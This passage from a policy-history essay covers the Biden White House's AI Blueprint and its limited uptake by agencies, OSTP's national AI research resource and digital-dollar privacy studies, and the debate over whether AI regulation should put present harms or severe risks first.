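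He accepted that the document had no legal force but thought critics were taking too narrow a view of it. He argued that the Blueprint might never have appeared if OSTP had held out for a law, and he hoped that campaigners, state legislators and agencies would take up its ideas. Friedler, speaking at Brookings, said that OSTP had given the principles White House backing and had begun to turn them into practice, though she did not claim that they were original. Jerome Greco, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, said that being able to cite a White House document gave his arguments some credibility.

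These replies make a reasonable case for publishing the Blueprint, but they do not answer the objection about companies. The Blueprint gave a good checklist to employers that already wanted to test their hiring software, but other employers could carry on as before.

Critics also objected to the exceptions for police and national security. According to OSTP's disclaimer, the principles do not limit any lawful activity of law enforcement or intelligence agencies, and notice "may not be appropriate" where it would expose police sources or methods. Yu said he was "extremely troubled" by this, although he still considered the Blueprint a major step forward. The blog A Future Worth Thinking About found that 14 of the document's 16 uses of "law enforcement" and 10 of its 11 uses of "national security" concerned reasons to set the principles aside.

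Brookings went further and described law enforcement as entirely exempt. That overstates the case, because the companion discusses predictive policing and faulty risk scores for prisoners, and lists facial recognition among the systems it should cover. The document prohibits nothing, so the disclaimer took no legal protection away from anyone. But with it the White House signaled to police forces that it would not press them very hard, in an area where mistakes can put people in jail. Venkatasubramanian acknowledged that police use of AI raised many known concerns and had "very little governance", and he called it work in progress.

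### The effect on federal agencies

Yu had reason to think that agencies needed prompting. By his count, only a few of the racial equity plans they published earlier in 2022 addressed technology at all.

A year after the Blueprint's publication, three researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for signs of change (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024, *Who Followed the Blueprint?*). Only five departments mentioned the Blueprint by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. The researchers counted 12 that had done work in line with at least one of its principles since October 2022, although they name only two exceptions, which would make the total 13.

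Even this work often had other origins. The health department had published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a guide to trustworthy AI that September. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 to comply with an executive order from Trump's first term. Public concern after ChatGPT's release probably contributed too. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's effect on the departments had been "limited to non-existent".

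That is a little stronger than their evidence allows. They did not interview officials, who could have used the Blueprint without citing it in public. They also did not study the private sector or independent agencies such as the EEOC and the Federal Trade Commission, which do much of the enforcement against companies. They acknowledged these limits. Still, if the Blueprint had changed much in its first year, more than five departments would probably have mentioned it.

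The study also treats executive orders as a competing influence, although some of them drew on the Blueprint. In February 2023, Biden ordered agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, which his order defined in nearly the same words as OSTP had. The next month, Macgillivray said the Blueprint offered a way to carry out this instruction. In October 2023, after Macgillivray had left, Biden signed a broader order on AI. It directed OMB, the President's budget office, to set minimum practices for federal agencies and described several of those practices as derived from the Blueprint.

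OMB issued the resulting guidance in March 2024. Mulligan and Bamberger explain that agencies had to consult affected communities, document the data behind their systems and meet stricter requirements when AI could affect people's rights. Nelson said that the administration had turned the blueprint "into a foundation". The guidance is the clearest case of the Blueprint's ideas becoming binding, but it came too late for Lage and colleagues to include in their first-year study. It applied to the government's own use of AI, so it did not cover a private employer's hiring tool.

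### State laws and the second Trump administration

Some states moved in the direction Venkatasubramanian had hoped for. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring, that gives people rights to notice and an appeal. It closely resembles parts of the Blueprint, though the resemblance alone does not show that legislators drew on it. In 2025, legislators delayed the law before it took effect.

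Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 orders on equity and AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need to revoke the Blueprint because it had never been government policy. OSTP's disclaimer remains on the archived Biden White House website.

OMB replaced its 2024 guidance in April 2025 but kept several of its requirements despite the change of president. Agencies still had to test AI systems with a large effect on people before using them, assess their impact, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The new guidance dropped the specific duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, in which he criticised Colorado's law by name on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results.

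## AI policy and the digital dollar in the Biden White House, 2021–2023

The Blueprint was one of several projects in the CTO office during Macgillivray's second term. He described others in a speech on 6 March 2023 at State of the Net, a technology policy conference in Washington. The White House published his prepared text, the fullest statement of his views from his time in government. He was speaking for the administration, though, and much of the speech promoted policies Biden had already announced.

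### The State of the Net speech

Macgillivray said that people in government had once seen a clear line between "tech" issues, such as network neutrality, and other subjects, such as health care. He thought they had since learned from hard experience that "all policy is tech policy". The failures of HealthCare.gov had shown that a bad website could endanger a major health law.

Macgillivray counted social scientists and lawyers like himself as technologists. The government still had fewer technologists than lawyers or economists, and he particularly wanted it to hire AI experts, a point that Rascon put first in a MeriTalk report on the speech. OSTP had money for only a few dozen posts, so he was mostly recruiting for other agencies, which would need his office less as they hired more technologists. He later said on a Lawfare podcast, *AI Policy Under Technological Uncertainty, with Alex “amac”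 Macgillivray* (Rozenshtein, Perault and colleagues, 2024), that the White House's policy councils now had people who were strong on technology, and the CTO's staff had to work out what else they could add.

Macgillivray wanted the law to limit what companies collect, use and share, not just make them disclose it, because "much of that data shouldn't be collected in the first place". He mentioned advertising platforms that sold access to people with clinical depression, and data brokers that sold the phone identifiers of pregnant women. People in either group have probably never heard of the company selling their data, so a privacy notice does little for them. Macgillivray had worked under Obama on making personal data easier to move, but now he wanted companies to hold less of it. He and Biden were asking for a general privacy law, which only Congress could pass.

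He was impatient with talk of sentient AI and robots taking over the world. He said other harms were "happening right now", such as software that unjustly rejected women's job applications, flagged students for cheating or denied Black patients care. He called AI's potential risks huge and did not rule out the doomsday scenarios, but he argued that the present harms deserved attention first.

### Shared computing and the research plan

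The speech also covered the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give American researchers shared access to computing power, data and tools. Few universities can afford to train an advanced AI model, so large companies do much of this research. Outside researchers struggle to check the companies' work or pursue questions with no obvious commercial value.

Congress ordered a study of the problem in 2020. OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the NAIRR Task Force in June 2021, six months before Macgillivray joined. Its 12 members were drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. After 11 public meetings, the task force published its proposal, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023.

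The task force wanted various providers to run the machines, instead of the government building one giant computer, and researchers to reach them all through a single website. A researcher at a small college who wanted to test a medical AI model for bias, for example, could apply there for computing time. Public data would sit in an open zone and patient records in a secure one with stricter controls. An ethics board would help set the criteria for judging the project's effects on privacy and civil rights, and the researcher would take regular training based partly on the Blueprint. Students, non-profits and small businesses could use NAIRR too.

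One federal agency would house NAIRR and pay an independent body to run it. A committee of agencies, co-chaired by the National AI Initiative Office, would set its direction. That office was part of Macgillivray's team, so the plan would have given his team a lasting say in a programme with a far larger budget than OSTP's. He did not sign the proposal, but in a statement in the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), he said that NAIRR would make AI research more equitable and the country more competitive.

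The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing and other resources, with $750 million of new investment every two years to keep them up to date. The body running NAIRR would need another $55 million to $65 million a year.

The NAIRR that exists in 2026 is much smaller than the one the task force proposed. The task force had suggested starting quickly with a pilot, and NSF launched one in January 2024. It has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the Trump administration is making NAIRR a permanent part of NSF's work, as Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out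 the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports. In September, NSF chose two university supercomputing centres to run it, and they will receive $35 million over five years, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). That is $7 million a year for much the same work that the task force had expected to cost at least $55 million.

Congress has also not yet passed a law establishing NAIRR. Members first proposed one in July 2023. The latest version is the U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), which four senators from both parties introduced on 29 April. A related House bill would rely on donations from companies and federal agencies instead of new funding from Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. NAIRR would then depend partly on wealthy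 organisations, although the task force wanted it to open up research that only they could afford.

Macgillivray's team also helped coordinate an update of the federal plan for AI research, which the administration released on 23 May 2023, as AIhub's *Latest AI announcements from the US Government include updated strategic plan* (2023) reports. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) keeps the eight strategies of the 2019 version, on subjects such as safety, shared data and training researchers, and adds a ninth on working with other countries. The plan's 27 writers all worked outside OSTP. Although ChatGPT had come out six months before the release, they fitted generative AI into the existing strategies, for example by calling for research on how to measure its risks.

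### The meeting with AI company chiefs

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) lists Prabhakar, the Director of OSTP, among the participants, but not Macgillivray. Data & Society counts the meeting as part of his portfolio, so he probably helped prepare it, though his exact role is unclear.

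Biden and Harris told the executives that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. Officials asked them to follow the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two sides discussed how companies could be more open about their systems, test them properly and protect them from attackers. The executives agreed that more safeguards were needed, but their only commitment in the official account was to keep talking to the administration.

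The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists three announcements from the same day. NSF would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25. OMB would publish draft rules that summer for the government's own use of AI. And seven developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would let thousands of people test their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The Blueprint had called for independent testing, but this exercise covered models that already existed, and the companies took part voluntarily.

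Macgillivray left on 8 June, before the administration's two best-known actions on AI. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July, and Biden signed his broad executive order on AI in October. Macgillivray has since written that he worked on the companies' commitments while in government. Prabhakar did not think the commitments were enough. In August she told the Associated Press that market pressures limited how far any company could go and that government had to do its part, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be...*.

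### The digital dollar study

OSTP's study of a central bank digital currency (CBDC), in this case a digital US dollar, had little to do with AI, but it illustrates how the office approached a technical subject. Most people already hold dollars electronically in bank accounts, but that money is a debt the bank owes them. A CBDC would instead be a liability of the Federal Reserve, like a banknote.

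In March 2022, Biden ordered OSTP to evaluate how a digital dollar might work. The study came out in September, and Nelson, Macgillivray and policy adviser Nik Marda signed the White House post that explained it. Macgillivray's connection to the study is therefore better documented than his part in the Blueprint, although many agencies contributed to the study. In the post, the three stressed that OSTP was not recommending for or against a digital dollar.

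The White House's *Policy Objectives for a U.S. Central Bank Digital Currency System* (2022) set out the administration's goals in eight groups, covering matters such as financial stability, national security, privacy and access for people without bank accounts. Officials did not rank the goals and acknowledged that some might conflict. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Technical Design Choices for a U.S. Central Bank Digital Currency System* (2022) examined 18 technical decisions, such as whether payments should work offline, and explained how each option would help or harm those goals.

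Transaction privacy was one of the hardest questions about a digital dollar. The government wanted a system that collected only the data it strictly needed but also helped catch money launderers and people financing terrorism. Collecting less data could protect the privacy of a patient who pays a clinic $200, but it could also make it harder to detect a criminal moving $90,000 through a dozen accounts.

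A very private system would protect the patient well. It might use zero-knowledge proofs, cryptography that can confirm a payment is valid without revealing its details. But some of these methods save so little information that investigators might not be able to trace the $90,000 later.

A more observable system could instead publish every payment under a pseudonym, as Bitcoin does. Investigators could follow the $90,000 from account to account, though they would still have to identify the accounts' owners. The patient would be worse off, because anyone who connected her pseudonym to her name could see her payment to the clinic and her other purchases.

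OSTP's third option was "layering". Banks or other intermediaries would record payments with suspicious features and keep the records for a fixed time, and the authorities would have to meet a legal standard to see them. OSTP warned that hackers could break into the records and that intermediaries might sell or lose them. A lot also depends on what counts as suspicious. If the system flagged only payments above $10,000, the criminal could send $9,000 at a time. To catch that, the system would have to look for patterns across many smaller payments, potentially including the patient's.

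The method was useful because it turned a general wish for privacy into options that engineers could build and politicians could debate. But it could not determine how much privacy to give up for a better chance of catching criminals, so someone worried about government surveillance and someone worried about terrorism could accept the whole analysis and still want different systems.

OSTP and NSF followed the study with work on a research agenda. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Objectives for Digital Assets Research and Development* (2023) drew on more than 100 public comments and included research that could support a digital dollar. Trump ended the government's work on a CBDC on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. His order revoked Biden's and barred federal agencies from establishing, issuing or promoting a CBDC, which he considered a threat to financial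 stability, privacy and national sovereignty. Officials under Biden had treated stability and privacy as problems for the design to solve.

### Present harms and severe risks

When Macgillivray complained about doomsday talk, he was taking a side in an argument among people who all wanted AI regulation. In CSET's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside*, Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold describe the argument as one between "doomers", who worry that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and "ethicists", who care more about existing problems such as surveillance and unfair labour practices. They warned that while the two camps fought each other, technology companies and investors were preparing to oppose controls of either kind.

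Macgillivray made a better case for his priorities after he left government. In *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (2024), he argued that nobody knew how much future AI systems would cost. If each new model cost billions of dollars, only a few organisations could build one. But one team had spent $300 adapting a public model into Vicuna, a chatbot it claimed was not far behind the leading systems. If others could do the same, rules aimed at a handful of large companies would miss most of the industry. He thought the voluntary commitments were important but had this weakness.

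New abilities in AI models often surprised even their developers, so Macgillivray thought it impossible to say when, or whether, AI would help someone create a novel biological weapon. But AI was already causing harm, which by then included wrongful arrests and fake intimate images. Laws against these harms would be worth having however the technology developed, and a regulator could check whether the laws worked. He also expected the same problems to recur on a larger scale if AI became more powerful.

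When Rozenshtein and colleagues suggested that uncertainty might be a reason to wait, Macgillivray replied that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, since copyright law and a patchwork of privacy laws already applied. He said the choice was whether to keep those rules or write better ones. He had studied decision-making under uncertainty as an undergraduate and recalled experiments in which people would make the same choice whether event A or event B happened, but a different one when they did not know which to expect. He feared that policymakers would make this mistake with AI. He said they should work out what they would want in each case, and if a federal privacy law would help in both, they should pass it now.

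His model for AI regulation was the fuel economy law of 1975. Congress set targets for cars without knowing whether manufacturers could meet them, and left the methods to industry and the Department of Transportation. Fuel economy almost doubled by 2022, although the standards stagnated from 1985 to 2011. For AI, Congress could establish people's rights and let an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce them and work out the details as the technology changed. He admitted that this had become harder since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

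Uncertainty can also be a reason to put severe risks first. Kolt (2024) writes of "algorithmic black swans", disasters caused by unsafe AI that, like the 2008 financial crisis, would be hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. AI often advances suddenly, so a government that waits for proof of a severe danger may not get it until the disaster happens. A pandemic cannot be undone, whereas an employer can fix a biased hiring tool and reconsider the people it rejected. Governments also need time to hire experts, develop tests and obtain legal powers, so they have to start before they know whether they will need any of these.

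Macgillivray's 2024 argument is only a partial answer to this. He wanted more transparency and better ways to assess AI, which would help a government notice a new danger. But he also wrote that regulation should not depend on a capability that does not yet exist. That is reasonable for discrimination, where regulators can learn from one case and prevent the next, but it is a poor rule when the first case could kill a great many people.

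His 2023 speech had been weaker still, because it compared real victims with robots taking over the world. A model does not have to be sentient, or want anything, to help someone make a biological weapon. Two months later, the White House's own fact sheet listed biosecurity and cybersecurity among its concerns about AI. Macgillivray recalled on the podcast that he had once asked an AI leader why models would keep improving with more computing power. The leader replied that they always had, and Macgillivray could not say why they would stop. As of late 2026, models were still improving with more computing power.

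Severe risks had by then become harder to dismiss as speculation. In August 2026, after AI companies disclosed serious incidents involving their agents, LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, held an event on how the government should respond. LawAI argued that voluntary reporting had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reports and a government response plan "in place before the next major incident". Its general approach, which it calls "radical optionality", is close to Macgillivray's and favors policies that keep options open while it is uncertain how AI will develop. But LawAI wants the government to prepare for severe incidents as well as enforce the law against familiar harms.

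Federal policy has moved in this direction too. In June 2026, Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework is a licensing system in practice. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request.

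Early access lets officials look for dangerous capabilities before the public can use a model, which the tests at DEF CON could not do. It does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program, so there is still a case for Macgillivray's priorities. The new system also assumes that a few companies control the best models, the kind of assumption he warned against in 2024. If others can build equally capable models cheaply, the government may have no one to ask for early access.
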